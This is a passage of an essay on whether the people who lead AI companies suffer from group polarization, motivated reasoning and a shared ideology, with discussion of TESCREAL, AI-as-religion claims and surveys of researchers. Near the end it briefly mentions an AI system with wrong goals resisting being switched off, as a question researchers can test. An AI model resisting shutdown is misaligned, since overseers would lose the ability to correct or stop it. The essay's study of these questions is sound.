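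Some participants change their minds a great deal. At one of Fishkin's events, Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%, according to Colorado Politics (2026). Many of these Republicans had worried about crime and unpaid taxes, and the discussions included evidence that undocumented immigrants commit few crimes and do pay taxes.

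One striking result could be a lucky case, so the larger record matters more. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, collected the results of 21 deliberative polls with 5,736 participants. They placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and calculated each group's polarization on each issue as

P = (average after − average before) × S

where S is +1 if the group began above 0.5 and −1 if it began below. A positive P means that the group moved toward the extreme it was already nearer to. A group that moves from 0.60 to 0.65 has a P of 0.05, and so does one that moves from 0.40 to 0.35.

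Luskin and colleagues studied 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue, and groups polarized in about 45% of them. The average P was −0.022, a tiny move toward the middle. The average participant moved by 0.2 on the scale, in one direction or the other, so the small average P wasn't due to people refusing to change their minds.

Fishkin worked on this study, so he was helping to evaluate his own invention. But Sunstein (2000), the best-known advocate of the view that discussion polarizes groups, also accepted that Fishkin's groups don't systematically polarize. He attributed this to the setting, in which participants receive material with competing claims about each issue.

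Luskin and colleagues think it also helps that the groups don't have to reach a decision, and that moderators discourage people from announcing which policy they favour. They admit that there is little systematic evidence about which features matter.

A board meeting has hardly any of these features. Directors are not chosen at random, management usually writes their briefing papers, and they meet to make decisions together, often by open vote. On that evidence, a board is more like the Colorado groups than a deliberative poll. The difference between those two also suggests that polarization depends heavily on who takes part and what they have read.

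### Are political elites more extreme than voters?

In the United States, politicians seem to be further apart than the people who elect them. In 2010 Joseph Bafumi and Michael Herron used survey answers and voting records to place members of Congress and voters on the same scale. Members were more extreme than their constituents, and when a seat changed parties, one relatively extreme politician usually replaced another.

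David Broockman has since argued that scales like this make voters look more moderate than they are. Someone who wants very high taxes on the rich and the deportation of all undocumented immigrants lands near the middle of the scale, though neither opinion is moderate. Politicians tend to hold a party's whole set of positions, so their views don't cancel out this way. The claim that elites are more consistent than voters is therefore safer than the claim that they are more extreme on every issue.

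American judges have become more partisan. Cohen and Dehejia, in *Judges Judging Judges*, analysed more than 400,000 appeals from 1985 to 2020 and found that appeals judges increasingly took account of the trial judge's politics, particularly in the last two decades. In cases that set precedents, panels of Democratic judges were 6.9 percentage points more likely to reverse a Republican trial judge than a Democratic one.

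None of this shows that conversations among elites made them extreme. Parties choose candidates, and presidents choose judges, partly for their views, so many members of these groups already held strong opinions when they joined.

### What militant groups add

Sunstein (2009) applies group polarization to terrorism. He argues that like-minded people who separate themselves from everyone else can dismiss whatever outsiders tell them, and nothing then interrupts them as they grow more extreme. He thinks ordinary people can come to commit violence this way.

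Friendship often draws people into such groups before they share the ideology. Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer, studied the biographies of members of al-Qaeda and related networks and found that most had joined through friends or relatives. But many groups of friends with similar opinions never hurt anyone. Because Sageman studied people who had already joined, his evidence is better for explaining how recruits joined than for predicting which friends will become militants.

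In 2008 Clark McCauley, the psychologist who had re-examined Janis's cases, and Sophia Moskalenko described twelve mechanisms by which people and groups become radical. Some act on individuals, such as a personal grievance, love for someone already in the group, or small steps that each make the next one easier. Others act on whole groups. Discussion makes like-minded members more extreme, isolation and danger bind them together, and rival groups compete for the same supporters by becoming more radical.

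Several of these mechanisms could plausibly operate in an AI company. Anthropic's founders, for example, knew one another before they started the company, and developers compete for investors and researchers by announcing bolder goals. A project can also reach a dangerous point through a series of steps that each looked reasonable.

The comparison fails in other ways too. Militants often live in hiding, and the threat of prison or death makes them depend on one another, while directors go home to their families, talk to lawyers and reporters, and have legal duties to shareholders. Findings about militants apply much better to a secluded group such as the Zizians than to a board or a cabinet. American police have linked the Zizians, a small circle with roots in AI-focused communities, to several killings.

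The mechanism that transfers most easily to a company is the loss of its more moderate members, which requires no violence or secrecy. McCauley and Moskalenko noticed that when a state cracks down on a movement, its less committed members give up, and those who remain are more radical on average. Resignations can have the same effect on a company. Suppose ten senior employees rate how fast their company should develop AI, from 1 for stopping to 10 for full speed, and each gives a different number. Their average is 5.5. If the three most cautious resign, the average of the rest is 7, though nobody has changed their mind. The employees who answered 4 and 5 are now the most cautious people left. If they get tired of losing arguments and leave too, the average rises to 8.

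Discussion among those who remain then makes the group still more extreme, because they no longer hear the arguments of the people who left. Resigning from Anthropic let Jacob Coxon warn the public, but it also meant that he could no longer argue his case in company meetings. Shares that employees would forfeit by leaving keep some doubters in the company but also give them a reason to stay quiet.

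Unlike most militant groups, boards and cabinets must replace members who leave. Cyrus Vance, Jimmy Carter's secretary of state, resigned because he opposed the 1980 attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran. Carter replaced him with Edmund Muskie, who also favoured diplomacy, so the cabinet didn't lose that point of view for long. The effect of a resignation therefore depends on who picks the successor. When a member of Anthropic's trust resigns, the remaining trustees pick the replacement.

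## Does expertise protect people from ideological reasoning?

The people who lead AI companies know their subject better than almost all of their critics, so one might expect their knowledge to protect them from the errors of like-minded groups. Psychologists have tested two opposing ideas about how knowledge affects bias. The first is that people misjudge evidence because they don't understand it, so those who understand it best should agree with one another more, whatever their politics. The second is that knowledge helps people defend what their group believes, so the best-informed people on opposing sides should disagree most.

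The rival idea depends on motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favors the conclusion one wants or one's group holds. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, studies a form he calls identity-protective cognition, in which people unconsciously interpret evidence in ways that keep them in good standing with their group.

### Better informed and further apart

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. They also tested participants' basic science knowledge and numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. They used a questionnaire about values to distinguish "hierarchical individualists", who respect rank and dislike collective interference in private decisions, from "egalitarian communitarians",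 who want more equality and shared responsibility.

In the whole sample, concern about the climate fell very slightly as science knowledge and numeracy rose, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.09 (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). If ignorance explained low concern, concern should have risen with knowledge. It did rise with knowledge and numeracy among egalitarian communitarians (0.08), but it fell among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). Egalitarian communitarians were already much more concerned, at 7.4 on the risk scale compared with 3.15, and the gap was widest among the people who knew most.

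A correlation of −0.12 accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in concern. The study is therefore good evidence that knowledge did not close the gap, but much weaker evidence that knowledge created it.

Kahan's explanation starts with how a belief affects the person who holds it. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries aloud about climate change might lose his friends, while his private opinion has no effect on the climate. He is better off agreeing with his colleagues, and if he is clever he will be better at finding reasons to agree.

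A leadership group has different incentives. If Corvane's directors wrongly believe that a model is safe, their own decision will cause the harm, so they have a reason to get it right that the refinery worker lacks. But they also have more to lose by disagreeing. One director lost her place on the safety committee for proposing a delay. It isn't clear which incentive would be stronger.

The pattern extends beyond climate change, though not to every scientific topic. In *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) used a large national survey to study Americans' views on six subjects. Views on stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change divided along political lines. On each of these subjects, at least two of three measures (general education, science education and science literacy) were associated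 with a wider divide. On nanotechnology and genetically modified food, education was not associated with a wider political or religious divide.

The climate result came from only 141 respondents, compared with 2,058 for evolution and the Big Bang. A survey also can't show that schooling caused the division, since people with strong political interests may read more. Still, the exceptions fit Kahan's view that very few facts become signs of group membership. Americans don't split by party over whether antibiotics work, for example. If he is right, experts would be most prone to ideological reasoning on questions where the answer marks someone as a member of the group. At an AI company, these might include how soon superintelligence will arrive or whether a pause is feasible.

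### The skin cream and the gun ban

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 American adults a small table of invented results and asked what it showed. Some people were told the results came from a trial of a skin cream. Others were told the same numbers compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that hadn't, a subject on which Democrats and Republicans disagree.

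McGill University's *When Numbers Get Politicized* sets out the arithmetic for the skin cream, and Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, give the figures for a gun-ban version:

| Group | One outcome | The opposite outcome | Share with the first outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who used the cream | Rash got better: 223 | Rash got worse: 75 | 75% |
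| People who didn't | Rash got better: 107 | Rash got worse: 21 | 84% |
| Cities with a gun ban | Crime rose: 223 | Crime fell: 75 | 75% |
| Cities without one | Crime rose: 107 | Crime fell: 21 | 84% |

People who used the cream were less likely to get better (223 of 298, or 75%) than people who didn't (107 of 128, or 84%). Most people conclude that the cream works, because they compare the 223 users who got better only with the 75 who got worse, or only with the 107 non-users who got better. The first comparison leaves out the people who didn't use the cream, and the second ignores the difference in group size. In the gun-ban version, the same shortcuts lead people to conclude that bans raise crime, although crime rose in a smaller share of cities with a ban than of cities without one. The researchers also swapped the column labels for some participants, so that the correct answer was that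 the cream worked or that the ban raised crime.

Overall, 59% of participants got the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing at random. Numeracy helped a lot on the skin cream problem, which 75% of the most numerate tenth got right. Only 57% of that group got the gun problem right.

Politics explained much of the drop. Kahan and his colleagues found that partisans were more likely to be right if the correct answer supported their side than if it contradicted their side. The gap was 25 percentage points among people who scored three out of nine on the numeracy test and 45 points among those who scored seven. The 20-point increase had a wide margin of error, 16 points either way.

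The researchers think numerate partisans accept the shortcut's answer when they like it and do the arithmetic when they don't. Numerate conservatives were 21 points more likely than less numerate ones to be right when the data showed that the ban raised crime, but only 3 points more likely when it showed that the ban reduced crime. For liberals, the gap was 32 points when the data showed that the ban reduced crime and 11 when it showed that the ban raised crime.

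A careful scientist could mislead a company this way without misjudging any test she checks. Suppose Corvane runs 20 safety tests. Ten give alarming results and ten give reassuring ones, and three tests in each group have a design flaw. The chief scientist looks for flaws only in the alarming tests and rightly discards the three flawed ones. The board sees seven alarming results and ten reassuring ones, when equal scrutiny would have left seven of each.

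### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the finding that numeracy worsens partisan bias. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one successful replication by an independent team, in Australia, along with six failed attempts and three with mixed results. One of the failed attempts, *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* by Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, used a modified version of the original study.

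Kahan's side contested some of this. In *Key Insight* (2017), a guest writer on the blog of his Cultural Cognition Project questioned whether one early failed replication, by Ballarini and Sloman, was convincing. The original team also argued that small samples of easily recruited people couldn't settle the matter. Stagnaro and his colleagues therefore used more than twice as many people, drawn from a representative panel that one of the original researchers had agreed was good enough.

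Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) ran the most recent large test with a political question from outside the United States, reported in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*. They asked British participants whether looser rules on Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had raised or lowered support for extremism.

| Study | Participants | Political question | Did numeracy enlarge the bias? |
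|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 Americans | Gun ban | Yes |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 Americans | Gun control and four others | No |
| Yu and Opfer | 1,000 Americans | Gun ban | Not by political identity, but yes by prior opinion |
| Gustafsson and colleagues, first experiment | 974 British residents | Prayer rooms | No |

Stagnaro and colleagues found more support for the bias than for the claim about numeracy. In their test, people were about 9 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics. Numeracy helped them equally whether the answer suited them or not. On gun control alone, the bias was 19 points in the less numerate half and 2 points in the more numerate half. This is the reverse of Kahan's result, but a difference that size could be due to chance.

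British participants with strongly authoritarian right-wing views chose the correct answer 54% of the time when it was that extremism had risen and 31% when it was that extremism had fallen. Those at the opposite end of the scale were correct 52% and 71% of the time, respectively. Highly numerate people lost part of their advantage on the political question, solving 68% of the problems about prayer rooms compared with 89% of those about skin cream, but the loss didn't depend on which answer suited their ideology.

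*Motivated reasoning about climate change* reports similarly mixed results. Numerate people were less biased in absolute terms but leaned toward their existing attitudes as much as others did. This suggests that skill makes people more accurate without reducing their tendency to favor what they already believe. The stronger claim, that clever people are the most biased, rests mainly on one experiment that most later teams couldn't reproduce.

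### Bias without a motive

Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised a more basic objection in 2021. Democrats and Republicans differ both in what they want to be true about guns and in what they already believe, and people can rely on those beliefs without wanting to protect an identity.

A reader might be 90% sure that a study of gun bans would find less crime, and know that her first glance at a table is right about 70% of the time. If she first reads the table as showing less crime, the chance that she is right is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03), or about 95%, and she can reasonably move on. If she first reads it as showing more crime, the chance is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or about 21%, so she ought to check. She would do the same if she didn't care about guns. A numerate reader who checks will find the right answer and a less numerate one may not, which is the same pattern that Kahan's team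 attributed to identity.

In three experiments that controlled for prior beliefs, Tappin and his colleagues still found an effect of political identity, but it was no larger among more sophisticated reasoners. Those reasoners did, fairly consistently, rely more on their prior beliefs. Yu and Opfer found a similar pattern when they analyzed their results by prior opinion, although they recruited people through an online marketplace and registered their plan after collecting data from 429 of them. Stagnaro and colleagues found that numeracy strengthened neither the effect of political identity nor that of prior beliefs.

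The innocent explanation isn't very reassuring for a leadership group. If Corvane's directors expect their model to be safe because they have spent years hearing arguments from people who agree, checking only the surprising results will preserve that expectation, even if the directors are honest. Protecting dissenters would help if the directors feared losing their friends, but if their beliefs are one-sided, they need evidence from somebody who started with different ones.

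Presenting data more clearly also helps. Yu and Opfer drew the same figures as proportions on a line, and accuracy was 75% higher than with a table, whether or not the answer suited people's politics. In the British study, a written explanation of the calculation barely reduced the bias, but putting the percentages in the table reduced it substantially in a second experiment with 1,004 people. This is encouraging for a board that reads simple test results, but less so for one that must judge a safety argument when experts disagree about the right calculation.

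### Hedgehogs and foxes

None of these participants interpreted data for a living. The best-known evidence on people who do comes from Philip Tetlock, who also studied Janis's historical cases. From the mid-1980s until 2003, he collected roughly 28,000 forecasts from 284 people whose jobs involved advising or commenting on politics and economics. The experts typically gave probabilities for three possible outcomes, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same.

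A common way to score such forecasts is to add up the squared gaps between the probabilities and what happened, so a lower score is better. Someone who knows nothing and gives each of the three answers a probability of one third always scores 0.67. An expert who puts 90% on one answer and 5% on each of the others scores 0.015 when right and 1.715 when wrong, so he has to be right about 62% of the time to match the person who knows nothing. An expert who is right half the time does know something, but this overconfidence gives him a worse average score than the person who knows nothing.

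On average, the forecasts of Tetlock's experts were little or no more accurate than assigning equal probabilities to every outcome, and simple rules that projected recent trends forward beat them. Specialists on a country did hardly better than well-read experts from other fields, although both beat university students. Doctorates, years of experience and political leaning made little difference to accuracy.

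The experts' style of thinking mattered more. Tetlock placed them on a scale between hedgehogs and foxes, terms he borrowed from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most events with one grand theory and confidently extend it into new areas. Foxes combine several partial explanations, qualify them and expect to be wrong fairly often. Foxes forecast better. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own speciality, where their extra knowledge seems to have given them more material to support their theory.

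Tetlock also asked experts in advance how far they would change their minds if their forecasts proved wrong. When that happened, many changed less than they had promised, and hedgehogs fell short the most. They said they had been almost right, or right but early. This failure to update is the first mark of ideological capture, and it appeared in people who worked mostly alone and whose colleagues had little power to punish them.

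The experts whom journalists consulted most were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues, probably because a bold story is easier to broadcast than a list of caveats. Investors may select founders in a similar way. A founder who can explain why an idea will transform the world is likely to raise more money than one who thinks it might under certain conditions.

Tetlock acknowledged that hedgehogs occasionally foresaw dramatic changes that foxes missed, though they also raised many false alarms. Several AI developers grew out of one big idea, that larger models trained on more data would keep becoming more capable, and it has served them well. But their success with that idea is weak evidence for their beliefs about politics or human nature.

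### Confidence outside the field

An engineer at Corvane who predicts a training run will need two more weeks finds out in two weeks whether she was right. After a hundred such predictions, she has either become good at them or learned that she isn't. Her belief that governments will never cooperate on AI safety might take 20 years to test. Her view on whether an AI system has moral worth may never be decisively tested, although her knowledge of how the system works is relevant to it. She might feel equally sure of all three, and her colleagues might defer to her equally on each.

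Feeling knowledgeable could be enough to produce the polarization in the surveys. Drummond and Fischhoff point to earlier studies in which people who merely thought they understood the science were also more divided. Skill at defending a position can't explain that result. If education makes people more confident even where they know little, it could push them toward extreme views without any motivated reasoning.

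Political scientists also predicted politics badly in Tetlock's research, so his results don't mean that the engineer should leave politics to them. She may do about as well as they do if she reads the news carefully. Her colleagues would be wrong to give her political forecasts as much weight as her training forecasts have earned. A board could guard against this by recording each director's predictions, with their subjects and probabilities, and checking the record on a subject before deferring to anyone about it.

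## Do the people building advanced AI share an ideology, and is it a religion?

Several AI leaders hold firm views on questions that nobody can settle soon, such as whether people should merge with machines or whether superintelligence will end disease. Some critics trace these views to a single ideology, and others think it works like a religion. If these critics are right, competition between companies offers less protection than it seems to, because every leadership group would start from the same assumptions and could make the same mistake.

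### The TESCREAL argument

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper in the journal *First Monday* on what they call the TESCREAL bundle, an acronym for seven movements. The descriptions below follow Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a summary of their paper.

| Movement | Central idea | Associated with |
|---|---|---|
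| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become "posthuman", with longer lives and greater abilities | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and order can grow without limit through technology and free markets | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will soon cause a break in human history | Ray Kurzweil |
| Cosmism | Our digital descendants should spread through the universe and remake it | Ben Goertzel |
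| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is where good reasoning matters most | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | The far future matters more than nearly anything happening today | Bostrom, MacAskill, Hilary Greaves |

Gebru and Torres's argument has four steps:

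1. The seven movements share so many people, funders and ideas that they form one bundle.
2. The bundle grew out of eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children.
3. People from the bundle started the race to build AGI and paid for much of it.
4. AGI projects have therefore inherited the prejudices of eugenics. They harm marginalised groups and centralise power while their leaders talk about safety, a charge the pair also make in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page on the website of Gebru's research institute.

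These movements share members. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and his book *Superintelligence* later influenced Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky was active among the extropians, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 and started LessWrong, the rationalists' main website, in 2009.

The link to eugenics is through the biologist Julian Huxley, who named transhumanism in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres also cite 1996 messages from an extropian mailing list in which leading members ranked races by intelligence.

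They trace the race to AGI through its funding. Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis approached Peter Thiel for funding after a conference about the Singularity, and Elon Musk invested too. In 2015 Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder, later added $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, including $500 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried.

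Some of the links are weaker than this. Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director advises xAI.

Longtermism adds a calculation that worries Gebru and Torres. Bostrom estimated that the reachable universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people. If so, lowering the chance of human extinction by one part in 10²⁴ would save 10³⁴ lives on average, compared with about 8 billion people alive today. Torres fears that people who accept this reasoning will neglect or harm the living.

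Gebru and Torres also think that AGI is bad engineering, because engineers test a product against the job it has to do, and AGI has no fixed job. They want developers to go back to narrower systems that engineers can test.

### Rivals in one bundle

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan objects that Torres treats opponents as a single movement. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to build AGI without killing everyone, and wants to stop the research indefinitely. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and blames people who delay it for deaths it could have prevented. Because Torres's category includes both men, it can't be used to predict whether a company will speed up AI development or stop it.

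Brennan doesn't completely reject the term "TESCREAL". Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will get very strange soon, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and equal laws. People who mostly talk to others who share their premises can forget that those premises are controversial. According to Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Andreessen's Twitter profile once included the word "TESCREAList", though he may have meant it as a joke.

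Brennan objects that Torres writes as if anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas accepts all of them. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle space. The definitions are also in dispute. Brennan defines longtermism as the belief that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics, which is much milder than the version in the table.

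Brennan also thinks that people work on AI safety because they expect dangerous AI within decades, and that hardly anyone does it because of a tiny probability multiplied by trillions of digital people. A 10% chance that AI will kill everyone now alive amounts to 800 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. On this reading, Torres and the longtermists disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is, and only a little about philosophy.

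The shared ancestry is the weakest evidence of a common ideology. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression, and using them doesn't make an economist a eugenicist. Ancestry would matter if people in these movements still acted on the old ideas. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, has described an internal scoring system that deducted points from a candidate with an IQ of 100. Her account concerns only one of the seven movements, but it supports Gebru and Torres's argument better than anything in Huxley's career does.

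### Torres's latest version

In an October newsletter post, *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) uses "TESCREAL" as a name for the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley and "TESCREAList" for anyone who accepts it. The post is about successionism, the view that it would be good, or acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. Torres thinks journalists who write about successionists overlook a larger group, who want to replace our species with transformed versions of themselves.

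Torres's examples are Altman and Dario Amodei. Altman has argued that people will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and he signed up with a company called Nectome to have his brain digitised if he dies first. Amodei has written that human minds running as software "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", though he said this carries risks.

Torres accepts that Amodei would probably never say our species should die out, and that a person can want posthumans to exist without wanting them to replace us. But Torres thinks that in practice they would soon replace us, because they would have no use for ordinary people, who would be taking up resources that posthumans could use.

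This prediction could be right, and if so, it would be a good reason to oppose Amodei's ideas. But a mayor who builds a motorway doesn't want the crashes, even if his critics predict them correctly. To show that Amodei wants humanity to end, Torres would need evidence that Amodei shares the prediction and goes ahead anyway.

The new definition also makes the 2024 argument harder to defend. If TESCREAL is just a name for what Silicon Valley believes, it can't explain why Silicon Valley believes it. Only the history can do that, and it includes the weak link to eugenics. The movement also doesn't seem to have a single orthodoxy, since Torres describes a major dispute within it over who should replace humanity and expects that dispute to become more public.

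### Is it a religion?

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He found that both describe a corrupt present world that will soon be replaced by a perfect one, which believers will enter in new and better bodies. In a 2026 essay for TIME, *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, Bucar argues that technology leaders' eschatology, their beliefs about how history ends, is shaping how AI is developed behind closed doors.

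Salvation is the easiest feature of religion to find among the people building advanced AI. Kurzweil promised in 2006 that people would transcend their "frail bodies" and that illness would disappear. Altman's arrangement with Nectome, a brain-preservation startup, is a practical step toward life after death.

There is also an end time, and some people have given it a date. Kurzweil expects the Singularity in 2045, and Yudkowsky once predicted it for 2025. But a date can turn out to be wrong, and people can change their minds. Yudkowsky founded his institute hoping to bring about superintelligence, and he now thinks it would probably kill everyone. Someone who keeps postponing the date without ever changing their plans would be much closer to ideological capture.

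Many religions also have an elect, a chosen few. Gebru and Torres argue that AI leaders justify building AGI by promising paradise and by citing the risk of doom as the reason only the right people can be trusted with the work. The belief that only some people can be trusted flatters those who hold it, but it is sometimes correct, as when the operators of a nuclear power station think that only trained people should run the reactor.

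The evidence of ritual is thin. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had led staff at a party in chanting "Feel the AGI!" and had burned a wooden effigy representing a badly aligned AI. Sales teams also chant, so chanting alone is weak evidence of religion. It also hadn't produced much unity at the top, since Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman within a year of the party. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded a church, Way of the Future, to worship a godhead based on AI. He later closed it and said in 2023 that he was bringing it back, but no major AI company has adopted his creed.

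Thiel uses the most explicitly religious language, but his religion is Christianity. In private lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he suggested that the Antichrist could take power by promising to protect people from catastrophes such as those predicted for AI. According to press reports based on recordings, he named Yudkowsky as an example of the type. Years earlier, he had given Yudkowsky's institute more than $1.6 million. Gebru and Torres place both men in the same bundle.

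Even if beliefs about AI matched those of a religion perfectly, that would not settle whether AI is dangerous. Astronomers also have a belief about the end of the world. They expect the Sun to make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, and they support this with physics. Researchers can likewise run experiments on whether an AI system with the wrong goals would resist being switched off. Brennan adds that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933. If that is enough to make a community religious, most reform movements are religions.

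The comparison is more useful for studying how a company treats its doubters, since strict sects often shun theirs.

### What executives publish

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, looked for a shared belief in the writings of AI executives and investors. The "doctrine" is an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to complex social problems. Pérez-Urbina started with 19 people, including the heads of leading AI companies and partners at venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. The study narrowed 32 texts to 14, two each by the seven people who had engaged most with the subject: Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Suleyman, Sundar Pichai of Google, and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. These texts date from 2017 to 2025.

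Pérez-Urbina labelled sentences that expressed the doctrine, contradicted it or responded to worries about AI. Each label counts for one or two points per 1,000 words, and two formulas combine the totals:

Adherence = points for the doctrine − points against it

Balance = the smaller total ÷ the sum of both

Suppose Corvane's chief executive publishes a 1,000-word essay in which five sentences acknowledge a risk and three propose a technical safeguard. Each acknowledged risk counts one point against the doctrine and each technical solution counts two points for it, so the essay has 6 points for and 5 against, an adherence of +1 and a balance of 0.45. If the three sentences had proposed new laws instead, each would have counted two points against the doctrine, and adherence would have been −11.

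This is a reasonable measure of faith in technical fixes but a poor measure of complacency about AI. A researcher who proposes technical research because they think the danger is mainly technical will score as a believer. Rebutting a critic also adds a point for the doctrine, so executives who deny the charge can raise their scores.

The typical text leaned moderately toward the doctrine, but the texts varied widely. Andreessen's two were extreme and one-sided, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy were strongly against it. Suleyman's 2024 essay also leaned against it, and Khosla's from 2017 was close to neutral. Pérez-Urbina uses "benign techno-optimism" for the views of writers who expect AI to bring enormous benefits but say that laws and institutions must steer it, as Amodei does in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.

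Even so, ten of the 14 texts both described a near-utopian future and claimed that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. Thirteen acknowledged some risk, then managed, justified or resolved it in a way that favoured technology. The exception, Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, acknowledged no concerns.

Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one. Pichai went from slightly against the doctrine in 2020, when he argued for regulating AI, to strongly for it in 2025. The most extreme scores in both directions came after ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Pérez-Urbina links the rise to new investment, competition with China and the Trump administration's support for the industry.

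With only two texts per author, a difference between them may reflect the occasion rather than a change of mind. Amodei was bound to discuss risk more in his remarks on a safety policy than in his essay on what AI could achieve, and Pérez-Urbina warns against reading such differences as changes of conviction. If executives do adjust their message to suit the market and the government, their essays are partly advertising. That is evidence against a fixed doctrine, but it also makes their published words a poor guide to what they say in private.

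### What researchers say in private

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 people, including seven who worked at frontier developers, four who used to work at one and nine academics. The interviews covered AI systems that could do AI research, and an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster until the process no longer needs people.

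Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Beyond that, where they worked seemed to shape how they thought. Everyone at a frontier developer had engaged with these scenarios and said they discussed them regularly at work, which their leaders encouraged. Most of them saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One doctoral student said that raising such ideas at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

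Both groups had reasons for their views besides the evidence. A professor said that academics who don't criticise seem uninformed. A researcher who had left a frontier developer said that insiders had watched sceptical arguments fail every couple of years. Insiders may therefore be better informed, but more sceptical interviewees pointed out that companies dependent on investors have reason to exaggerate.

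People who already believe in AGI are more likely to join the companies building it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new AI graduates expect an intelligence explosion. If half of those 100 join frontier developers, along with 5% of the other 900, the companies hire 50 believers and 45 others. Just over half of the new staff would be believers, even if nobody at the companies had persuaded anyone.

But people inside the companies do not all agree. One current employee told Field and colleagues that these discussions happen at work even among people who "are not believers in AGI or something". Another objected to the "all or nothing view" of self-improving AI and expected gradual change. A third thought that AI might reach a threshold such as automating AI research and that this could turn out to be "not that big of a deal". Altman, by contrast, has written that the creation of increasingly capable AI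 may be the most consequential fact in history so far. The public statements by Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger in September 2026 show that people at Anthropic also disagree about safety.

These interviews can't show how common such doubts are. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and those who accepted probably found the subject more interesting than those who didn't. Ten came through personal contacts and recommendations. All seven current employees were research scientists, so the interviews don't cover the companies' lawyers, salespeople or office managers, many of whom may have taken the job for the pay. A company that hires quickly also has little time to teach its leaders' philosophy to new staff.

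The interviews also count against the claim that ideology explains the race to build powerful AI. A professor from China said that Chinese AI companies don't think about taking over the world and "just want to use AI to make some money". This is one person's impression, but if it is accurate, companies can build advanced AI without the seven ideologies, and the profit motive may explain much of what American companies do too.

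### Doctrine, vocabulary or camps?

The evidence fits several quarrelling camps much better than one ideology shared across the industry. Andreessen wants AI developers to go faster, Amodei wants laws and institutions to steer the technology, and Yudkowsky wants the work to stop. People who shared a doctrine should reach more similar conclusions about what to do. Calling their ideas a single religion hides these disagreements.

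The people building advanced AI share a vocabulary, but they can mean different things by the same term. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, who popularised the term, meant a program with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. So two executives who both say AGI is close may be predicting different things.

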